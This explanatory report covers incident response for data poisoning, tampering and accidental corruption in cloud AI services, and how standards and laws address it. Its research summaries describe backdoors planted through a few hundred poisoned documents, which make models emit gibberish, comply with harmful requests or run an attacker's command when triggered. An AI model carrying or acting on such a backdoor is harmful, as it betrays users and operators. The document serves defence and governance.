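# Incident response for data poisoning and data integrity incidents in cloud AI services

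## Cloud AI services and the ways their data can be corrupted

A cloud AI service lets customers train, adapt, store or query AI models on a provider's computers. Customers include a shop that rents a chatbot to answer its shoppers and a hospital that adapts a general model to its own clinical notes. Neither can inspect most of the data its model depends on. If an attacker corrupts that data, or an engineer damages it by mistake, the customer may notice odd answers or nothing at all. The provider is then largely responsible for incident response, which means finding the problem, limiting the harm and restoring reliable service.

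Several companies are usually involved between the raw data and the person typing a question. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), a catalogue of 243 security objectives for cloud-based AI, defines five roles. The cloud service provider runs the underlying computers and storage. The model provider develops, trains and distributes models. The application provider builds a product on top, such as the shop's chatbot, and the AI customer uses it. An orchestrated service provider may also run the platform that connects models to a business's other systems. One company can hold several of these roles.

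A corrupted document can enter through one company's systems and cause harm in another's, which makes it easy for the companies to blame each other. In *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project that writes security guidance, describes a model provider that blames the configuration, a cloud provider that blames its tenant, and an application team that blames the model's limitations. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) is an attempt to assign accountability before an incident.

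Contracts can settle part of how duties are divided between a cloud provider and its customers. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), advise organisations to define this division in their contracts, including whether a provider may switch off a service on its own authority. Their guide, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-61r3, also gives a reason to rely on providers, which see events across all their customers and may spot an attack before any one customer could.

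### Where corruption gets in

Corruption can end up in the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned) or in separate files that the service retrieves information from while answering. The difficulty of cleanup depends a good deal on where the corruption is.

Training data gives attackers the broadest way to alter a model's parameters. In pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous body of general text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller sets of examples, for instance so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. These smaller sets are also exposed, because organisations often gather them from crowdworkers or open-source communities and struggle to vet the contributions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that poisoning at this stage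 gives an attacker more precise control over a model's safety behaviour.

User feedback also becomes training data once a provider trains a model on it. Many developers train a second model, the reward model, on people's judgements of which answers are better, and use its scores to adjust the main model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a corrupted reward model can pass a backdoor on to the language model. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, applies the same security standards to feedback as to the original training data.

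Instead of the data, an attacker can also target a checkpoint, the saved copy of a model's learned parameters at one point in time. Anyone who can overwrite that file can replace the model, and inspecting the training data won't reveal the change. A checkpoint from another developer may already be corrupted when it is received. According to the NSA guidance, bad data compromises the models trained on it and any further models built on those.

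The retrieval index is a searchable store of documents, separate from the model, from which the service gives the model passages when it answers. A false document there takes effect without any training. An agent, a model that takes actions such as running commands, may also keep a memory between sessions, and one false entry can steer its later work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists both routes, along with the risk that one user's material contaminates the memory kept for another user. It also lists tool descriptions, the short texts that explain to an agent what each tool is for. System prompts and settings can be corrupted too. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a service places before every conversation, so a single altered line can reach every customer at once. It is also one of the easiest things to restore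 if someone kept the old version.

### Poisoning, tampering, accidents and drift

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that a model learns from or retrieves, in order to change the model's behaviour. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) gives the example of fake reviews that push a model towards certain products. The poisoner may not need access to the provider's systems, since the provider collects the material itself. Tampering does require access, because someone, such as an intruder with a stolen password or an employee with a grudge, directly changes a stored dataset, checkpoint or setting.

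Accidental corruption happens without an attacker. For example, if a script mistakenly shifts a column of labels by one row, the model learns the error as readily as it would a planted one. Drift is a gradual change in the data a model receives, so that it no longer resembles the training data, even though nobody has altered either. This can happen when a fraud detector processes payments made with a method that did not exist when it was trained.

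All of these problems can look alike from the outside, but the fix for one can make another worse. For example, teams usually respond to drift by retraining on fresh data, but if that data is poisoned, retraining adds to the damage.

Official definitions of an incident focus on attackers and rule-breaking, so they don't cover accidents well. Nelson and colleagues use the definition in US law, under which an incident jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority", or violates law or security policy. An engineer who damages a dataset with full permission fits this definition badly. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), proposes two categories: attacks on AI, such as data poisoning, and harm from misuse or malfunction. Responders often won't know at first which they have, but they can use the broader term "integrity incident" without guessing.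 It covers any unauthorised or mistaken change to data, model files or settings that makes an AI service's behaviour untrustworthy. It excludes drift, though responders still have to rule drift out.

### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption of earlier research on pretraining, that a poisoner had to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an implausible amount of text. The team, mainly from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters). They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when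 a particular trigger appears in its input. They chose a low-stakes behaviour, producing gibberish.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Success was measured by the increase in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each next piece of text is. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded writing. The trigger produced increases of more than 200, while without it the models wrote normally.

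The same team also tested fine-tuning, which many cloud customers do. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. On one 8-billion-parameter model, raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. The team found the same pattern when it ran a version of the experiment through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

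The 250-document pretraining result has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the largest commercial models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Anthropic, in its own account of the study, argues that attackers were already limited less by the number of documents than by the difficulty of getting them into a training set. Still, a provider can no longer assume that the size of its dataset protects it from poisoning.

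Two studies from 2026 tested whether poisoning survives later training, and they disagree about the effect of model size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each on clean data to become an agent that runs commands. The planted behaviour was running an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. With an unusual trigger that someone had to insert into the input, the figure for the largest agent was only 10.5%. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

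But 0.1% of that training set is a lot of text. In a single training run with the inserted trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents came to about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the 420,000 in the 250-document study. So an amount of poison that reliably made raw models produce gibberish only rarely made a finished agent carry out this more dangerous behaviour.

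*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a subtler effect, a preference for one named entity over another, planted through public web discussions. Fine-tuning removed proportionally more of this effect from larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. A preference for one name differs from a fixed response to a trigger, which may explain the disagreement. Whatever the explanation, a provider cannot rely on later training to remove poisoning, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would plant a dangerous command in one of today's largest models.

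### An invented provider, and why the usual repairs fall short

A hypothetical provider runs its own cloud, trains its own model and releases a retrained version every 7 days. On day 0, 250 poisoned documents arrive among 5 million new ones, or one in 20,000. The provider discovers them on day 49, after seven releases (from day 7 through day 49) whose training data included them. Its detection delay, the time between corruption entering a system and its discovery, is 49 days. By then customers have fine-tuned 40 models from the provider's releases, 31 of them from one of the seven affected releases. The provider still has to find out whether the poisoned documents created a backdoor in all seven releases and whether it survives in the 31 customer models.

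Suppose the provider's staff respond as they would to a hacked server, by isolating the machine, patching the hole and restoring a backup. Isolation keeps an intruder from reaching other systems, but the model has already been distributed in seven releases and 31 customers' versions. The patch stops more documents from coming in the same way, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from the earlier ones.

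Restoring last week's backup would not fix the model, because that copy is the day-42 release, which was trained on the same documents. The provider needs a model from before day 7 and a dataset from before day 0, and it has neither if it deletes backups after 30 days. Even if it has an old enough copy, restoring it loses seven weeks of updates. Deleting the 250 documents does not remove their influence from the model's parameters, which is why CoSAI lists recreating the model or retraining it from trusted baselines under recovery. Restoring from backup works much better for a corrupted retrieval index or an altered system prompt, because staff can replace the damaged file.

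### The response cycle and its documents

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of four phases, from preparation to a review afterwards. Organisations usually finished responding within a day or two at that time, according to Nelson and colleagues, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The current guide, SP 800-61r3, divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is continuous, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. Staff apply lessons to all six functions as soon as they learn them. CoSAI has worked out what each function involves for an AI system.

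| Function | General aim | An application to AI from CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy, expectations and policy | Decide who may put new model parameters into production |
| Identify | Understand current risks | Keep inventories of datasets, model files, prompts and dependencies |
| Protect | Use safeguards | Encrypt checkpoints and restrict access to the model |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Monitor the system and collect its logs |
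| Respond | Act on a detected incident | Switch to a safe snapshot, revoke leaked keys, tell affected users |
| Recover | Restore assets and operations | Retrain from trusted baselines and test before full return |

NIST has not settled whether AI incidents need new guidance. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asks which example incidents would justify it. Raunak and Cihon list updated practices for attacks on AI among NIST's planned work.

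Inside a provider, the cycle depends on four kinds of document, some of which laws and standards require. An incident response policy contains management's standing rules. According to Nelson and colleagues, it usually defines what counts as an incident and who must follow the rules, and names the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down systems. An incident response plan is the approved document that sets roles, severity levels, communication and escalation, which means passing an incident to people with more authority or skill, or to outside parties who must be told. A playbook gives step-by-step instructions for one type of incident, from recognising it to recovering from it, including the messages to send. Nobody can write a playbook for every situation, so Nelson and colleagues suggest starting with the most common types of incident. An incident record is the account responders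 keep while working on an actual incident, covering what they saw, who decided what, and when.

At the hypothetical provider, the policy might authorize the head of operations to withdraw a release. The plan would assign a severity level to a poisoned training set and list the people to call. The poisoning playbook would include a step for an engineer to identify every release made since the documents arrived. The incident record would either show the hour on day 49 when the engineer did this or have no such entry.

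## What standards and laws require providers to put in writing

Several laws and standards govern what goes into a provider's policy, plan, playbooks and incident records. Some are general security rules that apply to incidents in any computer system, and others deal specifically with AI. Few cover both incident procedure and the threat of poisoning, so a provider usually has to combine them.

In the European Union, cloud companies, data centres and other digital services must already follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which sets out the detailed requirements under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act will add cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates most heavily short of a ban. *prEN 18282*, a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, is meant to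 help companies comply with that article.

The other rules are mostly voluntary, though customers may insist on them. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes C5, a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services. SIM-01, the main criterion on incidents in an earlier edition, appears in myctrl.tools' *Policy for security incident management*. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) extends C5 to machine learning. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) contain the latest version of its AI Controls Matrix, released in June 2026. HITRUST, an American body that certifies organisations' security, has a requirement about incident plans for AI threats. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is one for managing AI.

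| Rule | Who follows it | What must be in place or in writing | Does it name poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 regulation, European Commission | Cloud providers and other digital services under NIS2, by law | Policy with roles, incident categories, escalation and communication plans, and manuals; procedures for containment, eradication and recovery | Not in its incident rules |
| C5, criterion SIM-01, earlier edition | Voluntary, but compulsory in parts of German health care | Rules for classifying, prioritising and escalating incidents; informing affected customers | No |
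| AIC4, BSI | Voluntary | AI-specific attacks included in risk management; C5 supplies the general framework | BSI's summary uses the broader term "AI-specific attacks" |
| AI Controls Matrix v1.1, Cloud Security Alliance | Voluntary | Policies, a response plan, triage, exercises, metrics, records and contacts | Not in its incident controls, but in audit guidance for other controls |
| HITRUST requirement on AI threats | Organisations whose assessment includes AI security | Plans or playbooks updated for AI threats; records of AI incidents | Yes |
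| ISO/IEC 27001 | Voluntary | Documented procedures for responding to incidents | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.8.4 | Voluntary | A plan for telling users about incidents | No |
| AI Act, Article 15(5), with the draft standard by CEN-CENELEC | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks; documentation of threats, measures and tests | Yes |

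### NIS2 sets out a full procedure

The NIS2 regulation has the most detailed legal requirements on procedure. It requires providers to have an incident handling policy that covers every stage from detection to reporting. The policy must include a system for categorizing incidents, plans for escalation and communication, and roles assigned to competent employees. It must also include the documents responders use, such as manuals, escalation charts, contact lists and templates.

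Providers must set criteria in advance for assessing suspicious events, and must reassess an event when new information arrives. Reassessment is useful for poisoning, which can look like an ordinary quality problem at first. Staff who log odd answers as a minor fault need a rule that lets them reclassify the event as an attack later.

The response procedures must include containment, eradication and, where necessary, recovery. The European Commission defines eradication by its purpose, preventing the incident from continuing or reappearing. Suppose the invented provider deletes the 250 poisoned documents and blocks the website they came from. If the documents left a backdoor in the seven affected releases, the incident is continuing and the provider has not finished eradication. The general wording therefore applies to a poisoned model, but an engineer who knows only that wording might well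 stop at deleting the documents.

The rules on backups leave a similar gap. Providers must have backup plans that cover recovery times, retention periods and assurance that the copies are complete and accurate, and they must regularly check the copies' integrity. An integrity check typically compares a file with a fingerprint taken when it was saved. The invented provider's poisoned day-42 release would pass this check because nobody has altered the file since it was saved. The provider also sets its own retention period, based on business and regulatory requirements. The backup rules don't require it to keep copies for longer than poisoning might take to discover, so it could delete them after 30 days.

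The logging requirements are more flexible. The regulation lists what logs should include where appropriate, such as changes to critical configuration and backup files. Datasets, checkpoints and retrieval indexes aren't on that list, but a provider must also draw up its own list of assets to log, based on a risk assessment, which can include them. The provider must protect the logs from unauthorised changes and, as far as feasible, synchronise the clocks of all its systems so that staff can match events across them. During an incident, responders must log their actions and record evidence.

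The regulation covers accidents better than the American legal definition of an incident does. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, call for an "all-hazards approach" and list human error alongside malicious acts. Accidentally shifting a column of labels by one row therefore falls within its aims, even if the engineer who did it had permission to edit the file.

Some requirements apply only where appropriate or feasible. A provider that decides not to follow one of these must document its reasons. Where appropriate, the provider's contracts should require suppliers to report incidents that threaten its systems, and should let the provider audit them or receive audit reports. For an AI service, suppliers could include companies that sell training data or developers of pretrained models that the provider builds on.

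### C5 and AIC4 divide the work between them

C5 has no legal force of its own, but German law makes it compulsory for some cloud services. Cloud services in German health care have needed a Type 2 attestation since July 2025, according to the auditing firm Rödl & Partner (2025). This attestation has to show that the provider met C5's requirements effectively over a period of time. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* adds that banks and government agencies often treat C5 as decisive.

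In the earlier edition, SIM-01 requires guidelines for classifying, prioritising and escalating security incidents. The provider must have a computer emergency response team and inform affected customers in a timely and appropriate way. Additional criteria include analysis plans for typical incidents and instructions for collecting data from a suspicious system so that it can still serve as legal evidence. For a poisoned model, that evidence would include the training data and the checkpoint as they were when staff found the problem, both of which an engineer could overwrite by retraining in a hurry.

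myctrl.tools' *Security Incident Management (SIM)* lists the incident section's other four criteria, which cover processing incidents, documenting and reporting them, users' duty to report them to a central body, and learning from them.

BSI published a new edition, C5:2026, on 7 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) counts 168 criteria in 17 domains and says they apply to all audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027. KPMG's *minimum requirements for security of cloud services* instead ties that date to the start of the assessment period. A provider whose audit begins in July 2027 and covers the previous year would need the new criteria under the first reading but might not under the second. According to KPMG, providers may also adopt the new edition early.

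C5:2026 still covers incident management, but a policy written for the previous edition may not pass. Coalfire, a security assessment company, found that the 2025 draft had stricter requirements for the content of policies and procedures. It is less clear how far C5:2026 deals with AI. Rödl & Partner described the draft as extending C5's focus to AI, but the main new topics in the final text are container management, supply chains, post-quantum cryptography and confidential computing, according to BSI as quoted in KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026).

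AIC4, from 2021, adds the AI threats and does not repeat C5's criteria. For example, C5 requires systematic risk management, and AIC4's criterion SR-02 requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks when doing it. DM-02 covers access to training and input data. A provider that follows both catalogues gets its incident procedure from C5 and its list of AI threats largely from AIC4. BSI advises that a customer usually needs audit reports on both.

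AIC4 is also becoming outdated, and BSI has decided not to update it while international work on testing AI continues. It was written mainly with methods such as random forests and deep neural networks in mind, and reinforcement learning was not an explicit focus. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model to a reward model's scores, so AIC4 is poorly suited to poisoning through user feedback.

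### The AI Controls Matrix keeps incidents and model security apart

The AI Controls Matrix has ten incident controls, SEF-01 to SEF-10. SEF-01 and SEF-02 require policies and procedures for managing incidents promptly and collecting forensic evidence, reviewed at least once a year. SEF-03 requires an incident response plan that includes a strategy for notifying internal departments, affected customers and business partners such as suppliers. Providers must exercise the plan (SEF-04), track metrics (SEF-05), triage events (SEF-06) and respond according to set categories and severity levels (SEF-07). They also need procedures for notifying others of breaches (SEF-08), secure incident records that they review for patterns (SEF-09), and up-to-date contacts for regulators and law enforcement (SEF-10).

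None of the ten controls mentions poisoning, and the examples in the audit guidance come from ordinary cloud security. The suggested exercise scenarios include a misconfigured access system and a takeover of the software that manages the cloud. The severity guidance suggests considering which machines and regions are affected and whether the incident affects one customer or several. These criteria work well for an outage, but at the invented provider, every machine in every region may be running normally while 31 customer models carry a backdoor. Its severity levels would also need to account for the number of affected releases and the models built from them.

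Two other controls, MDS-01 and MDS-08, protect the models themselves. MDS-01 requires policies and technical measures for a secure training pipeline. Under its audit guidance, auditors should verify the incident response procedures for the pipeline's infrastructure. This is the closest link between training and incident response in these controls.

MDS-08 requires providers to compare checksums of their checkpoints. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file changes the code. If an intruder overwrites a checkpoint, the codes no longer match. Under the guidance, providers should also have procedures for alerting staff and responding when a check fails, which they can use as a starting point for a playbook on tampering. But checksums don't detect poisoned training data, because the provider calculates the first code after the model has learned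 from it.

The minimum frequency for these checks is also low. Under MDS-08, they are due at least annually, depending on risk, or after a checkpoint changes hands. The invented provider makes about 52 releases a year. If it keeps each checkpoint for 30 days, a single annual check would cover only four or five releases. To cover them all, the provider would have to use the risk-based part of the rule and check every release.

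The matrix does mention poisoning elsewhere, in its guidance for MDS-10, which requires continuous monitoring of a model's performance. Under that guidance, auditors should examine whether the infrastructure ensures data good enough to avoid poisoning. A provider could therefore address poisoning in its monitoring documents and satisfy all ten incident controls with a generic plan, without connecting it to that monitoring.

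### HITRUST connects poisoning to the incident plan

HITRUST requires an organisation's existing detection and response processes to address "AI-specific threats (e.g., poisoning, evasion)", where evasion means crafting an input that makes a model go wrong. The organisation must update its incident plans or playbooks and consider AI threats in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. It must also record the specifics of any AI incidents and feed logs and alerts from its AI systems into its security monitoring.

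The requirement covers detecting and recovering from AI threats, but it doesn't list the steps that an updated playbook must contain. A provider could add a page on poisoning that contains only the instruction "retrain the model", with nothing about finding the affected releases or choosing a clean dataset. The assessment procedures also allow assessors to examine "written or undocumented" policies, which they score under HITRUST's rubric. An unwritten rule about who may withdraw a model isn't much use during an incident if the person who remembers it is unavailable.

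### Where the ISO standards fit

The European Commission based the technical requirements in its NIS2 regulation on standards including ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion on security controls, ISO/IEC 27002. A provider that already follows these two has probably written part of what the regulation requires, but still has to check the details. ISO/IEC 27035 covers incident management. The Cloud Security Alliance names it and NIST's incident response guide as recognised standards that a provider's incident policy can align with.

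Control A.8.4 of the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 is about communicating incidents. HITRUST cites it as one of the sources on the subject of its own requirement. Providers need a plan for telling users that a model is faulty, but such a plan doesn't cover how engineers should find or fix the fault.

### The AI Act names poisoning, but its duties start later

The draft standard for Article 15(5) covers measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on AI. It defines data poisoning and model poisoning separately. Data poisoning includes corrupting material that a model retrieves while answering, such as by putting a false document in a retrieval index. Model poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of components such as a model's parameters, training process or pretrained components, which would include an intruder overwriting a checkpoint.

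The CEN-CENELEC draft has five sub-clauses on data poisoning (Prevent, Detect, Respond, Resolve and Control), which fit within three pages, and a matching set on model poisoning. A separate clause covers documentation, including records of vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing, and another covers tests of resistance to poisoning. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use a different measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

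The brevity is partly deliberate, because the drafters left conventional cybersecurity to other standards and intended theirs to work alongside them. The draft standard focuses on attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system, whereas the NIS2 regulation also aims to protect against human error. A provider that wrote its documentation only for the draft standard could therefore have no response prepared for data corrupted by a faulty script, even if it had a good one for documents planted by an attacker.

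The duties fall on the provider of a high-risk AI system. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A cloud company that only hosts a hospital's own diagnostic system is not the provider, although its contract with the hospital may require it to help.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

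The standard is not final either. CEN-CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in January 2027. If the EU then cites it in its Official Journal, products that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Until then a provider can use the draft as a guide, but it may change.

### American guidance is still taking shape

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. NIST is working on a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile was a preliminary draft in January 2026, when NIST held a workshop to gather comments for the next version. Participants discussed how to keep the profile stable and asked for guidance on specific risks. These aims conflict, because a document that describes current attacks more precisely needs revising sooner. At the same workshop, NIST reported on its control overlays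 for securing AI systems, which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls.

A separate workshop in May 2026 covered AI incident management. NIST planned to present a roadmap for standards and practices, examine existing playbooks and identify gaps in current guidance. The agenda had separate sessions and breakout groups for attacks on AI systems and for harm caused by misuse and malfunction. The outcomes were meant to inform updates to existing guidelines and new recommendations. In the meantime, a provider that follows American guidance can use NIST's general incident response guide, but must work out its own response to poisoning.

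### How well the two kinds of rules fit together

The general rules prescribe incident procedure without naming poisoning. The NIS2 regulation is the clearest example, and the earlier C5 criterion and the ten incident controls in the AI Controls Matrix do the same. The AI rules that name poisoning vary in how much procedure they prescribe. AIC4 prescribes fairly little, since it relies on C5 for the general framework. HITRUST calls for updated playbooks and exercises, and the draft European standard has sub-clauses on responding to poisoning and resolving it, but neither is nearly as detailed as the NIS2 regulation on roles, escalation and records.

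The NIS2 regulation doesn't name poisoning but still covers it. This is a good legal approach, because a general duty to contain, eradicate and recover from incidents covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, while a list of named attacks goes out of date. However, the invented provider could have every document the regulation requires, including categories for outages, malware and stolen data, and still have no one on day 49 who knows that last week's backup contains the same problem. Another provider may have an excellent analysis of poisoning threats but no escalation chart, so the engineer who finds the documents doesn't know who can withdraw seven releases.

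### What a provider's documents need to contain

The list below combines the two kinds of rules. A few details, such as keeping backups for longer than the expected detection delay, go beyond what any single rule states, but the general duties are hard to meet for a poisoned model without them.

- A definition of an incident that includes both attacks and mistakes, and that names data poisoning, model poisoning and corruption of the retrieval index.
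- Roles for detecting, assessing and responding to incidents, including who may withdraw a model release.
- Incident categories and severity levels set in advance, with a category for poisoning, a way to count affected releases and customer models, and a rule for reclassifying an event when new facts emerge.
- An escalation chart, contact lists and message templates for staff, customers, suppliers and authorities, with the reporting deadlines that apply.
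- A risk assessment covering attacks on training data, checkpoints, user feedback and retrieval indexes, with the measures chosen, the tests performed and the reasons for leaving out any measure.
- A list of the systems and files to log, including datasets, checkpoints, system prompts and alerts from AI services.
- A poisoning playbook with steps for containment, eradication and recovery, which treats eradication as unfinished while a model in use may still carry the corruption.
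- A procedure for a failed checksum, and a schedule that checks every release.
- A backup plan with recovery times, integrity checks, restoration tests and a retention period longer than the detection delay the provider expects.
- Instructions for preserving suspect data and checkpoints as evidence before anyone deletes or retrains anything.
- Contract terms that require suppliers of data and models to report incidents, and that give the provider audit rights or audit reports.
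- A schedule of exercises that includes poisoning, with a record of the results and the corrections made.
- Protected incident records that show what responders did and when, what caused the incident and what the provider changed afterwards.

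## Preparing: records, clean copies and exercises

A playbook may include a step for finding every release trained on a poisoned document, but engineers can carry it out only if the provider recorded which documents went into each release. Staff can't create such records afterwards, because a web page collected in March may have changed by May, and an access that wasn't logged when it happened can't be logged later.

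Missing records also make the response less precise. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an AI incident reaches may suspend far more of its system than necessary. The invented provider has 40 customer models, 31 of which came from an affected release. If it never recorded which release each model started from, it has to treat all 40 as suspect, and nine customers lose a sound model.

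| What the provider keeps | What responders can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset snapshots: copies of the training data as it stood on a given date | When a document first appeared | Which of the changes did harm |
| Source records: where each item came from, and when | What else came from the same website, supplier or batch | Whether the source was honest |
| Hashes | Whether a file has changed since someone calculated its hash | Whether the file was sound at that time |
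| Signatures | Who vouched for a file | Whether they were right to |
| Lineage | Which releases and customer models depend on a dataset | Whether those models learned the bad behaviour |
| Access logs | Which account read or changed a file | Who was using the account, and anything outside the provider's systems |
| Fixed behaviour tests | Which release first behaved differently | Backdoors whose trigger is not in the tests |
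| Retained checkpoints and index copies | Whether an older version has the same fault | Which copy predates the corruption |

These records are most useful together. Suppose an engineer finds a single poisoned document on day 49. The engineer compares snapshots to learn that it arrived on day 0, then checks the source records for everything else that came from the same website that day. The engineer could then find the other 249 documents quickly, unless the attacker spread them over many sites.

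### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same checksum. Like any checksum, it detects only changes made after it was computed. The 250 poisoned documents were already in the dataset when the provider first hashed it, so the hash will still match on day 49.

If an intruder replaces both a file and its stored hash, comparing the two won't reveal the change. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests recording the hashes of training datasets before training starts in an append-only log, where nobody can alter or remove old entries.

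A digital signature ties a file's hash to the holder of a secret key. *Sentry* (2025) describes signing as a way to check that nobody tampered with a file on its way to the user. It calls for checks at every step from dataset to deployment, because attackers can strike at any of them. However, an employee who unknowingly signs a poisoned release still produces a valid signature.

The file that runs may also differ from the one that was signed. Developers often quantize a model, storing its parameters less precisely so that it needs less memory, which produces a new file with a new hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None recorded the software environment in which the publisher made the file, so outsiders could not use the records to confirm that it was a faithful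 copy of the original.

Missing records cause much of this problem. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the files of four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one common type of processor. A provider that quantizes its own releases can record these settings at the time, and hash and sign the quantized file. Even an exact reproduction would not expose poisoning in the original model, because the copy would be poisoned too.

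### Lineage

Lineage is the record of which data went into each model version and which models and deployments came from that version. Staff need to be able to trace forwards from a bad document to the customers it may have reached, and backwards from a faulty model to its data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for audit evidence that keeps model versions, training data and deployed systems traceable to one another. Microsoft's security guidance for cloud customers recommends a central model registry that holds each model's origin and approval history, along with logs of every attempt to register or deploy a model.

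A provider that builds on other people's models inherits the gaps in their records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, only 7.1% declared their training datasets in their metadata, the structured labels attached to each model, and 29.6% named a base model. The second figure overstates the gap, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. Before adopting a model, a provider should ask which training datasets and base model, if any, were used, because the developer may be hard to reach during an incident.

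An ordinary database can hold lineage, but anyone with the right access can edit it. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a prototype from Intel that makes such edits detectable:

1. The software hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves a training pipeline, and records what the pipeline did to them.
2. The pipeline runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that generates its own key. The software signs the record with this key.
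3. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. The records therefore form a chain from the finished model back to the data, and altering an early record breaks the chain.
4. The signed records go into an append-only log, where outsiders can check them.

In preliminary tests on fairly small models, the prototype added less than 8% to training overhead. But hardware support for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, remained a difficulty. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, published later in 2025, still lists efficiently binding training-data records to the resulting models as an open problem. For incident response, a complete registry in an ordinary database is more useful than a tamper-proof one with missing entries. The cryptography becomes useful when an intruder may have altered the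 records or a customer disputes them.

### Logs and behaviour tests

Access logs record which people and programs access the provider's files. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned from the security architect Sotiropoulos, recommends logging all access to sensitive datasets and raising an alert when anyone updates models or data outside the approved process. This could detect an intruder who overwrites a checkpoint, but it would miss the 250 documents because the provider's own collection program fetched them in the normal way, and the log would list only that program.

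A separate set of logs covers what customers asked and received. CoSAI's list of details to keep includes the time, the user, the prompt, the answer, the model version and any documents the service retrieved. Staff can use the model version to find every customer who got an answer from an affected release, and the document records to find every customer for whom the service retrieved a false document from its index. CoSAI advises keeping the raw answers because a model may respond differently to the same prompt. It also advises tracking which user inputs end up in training data, which matters for poisoning through feedback.

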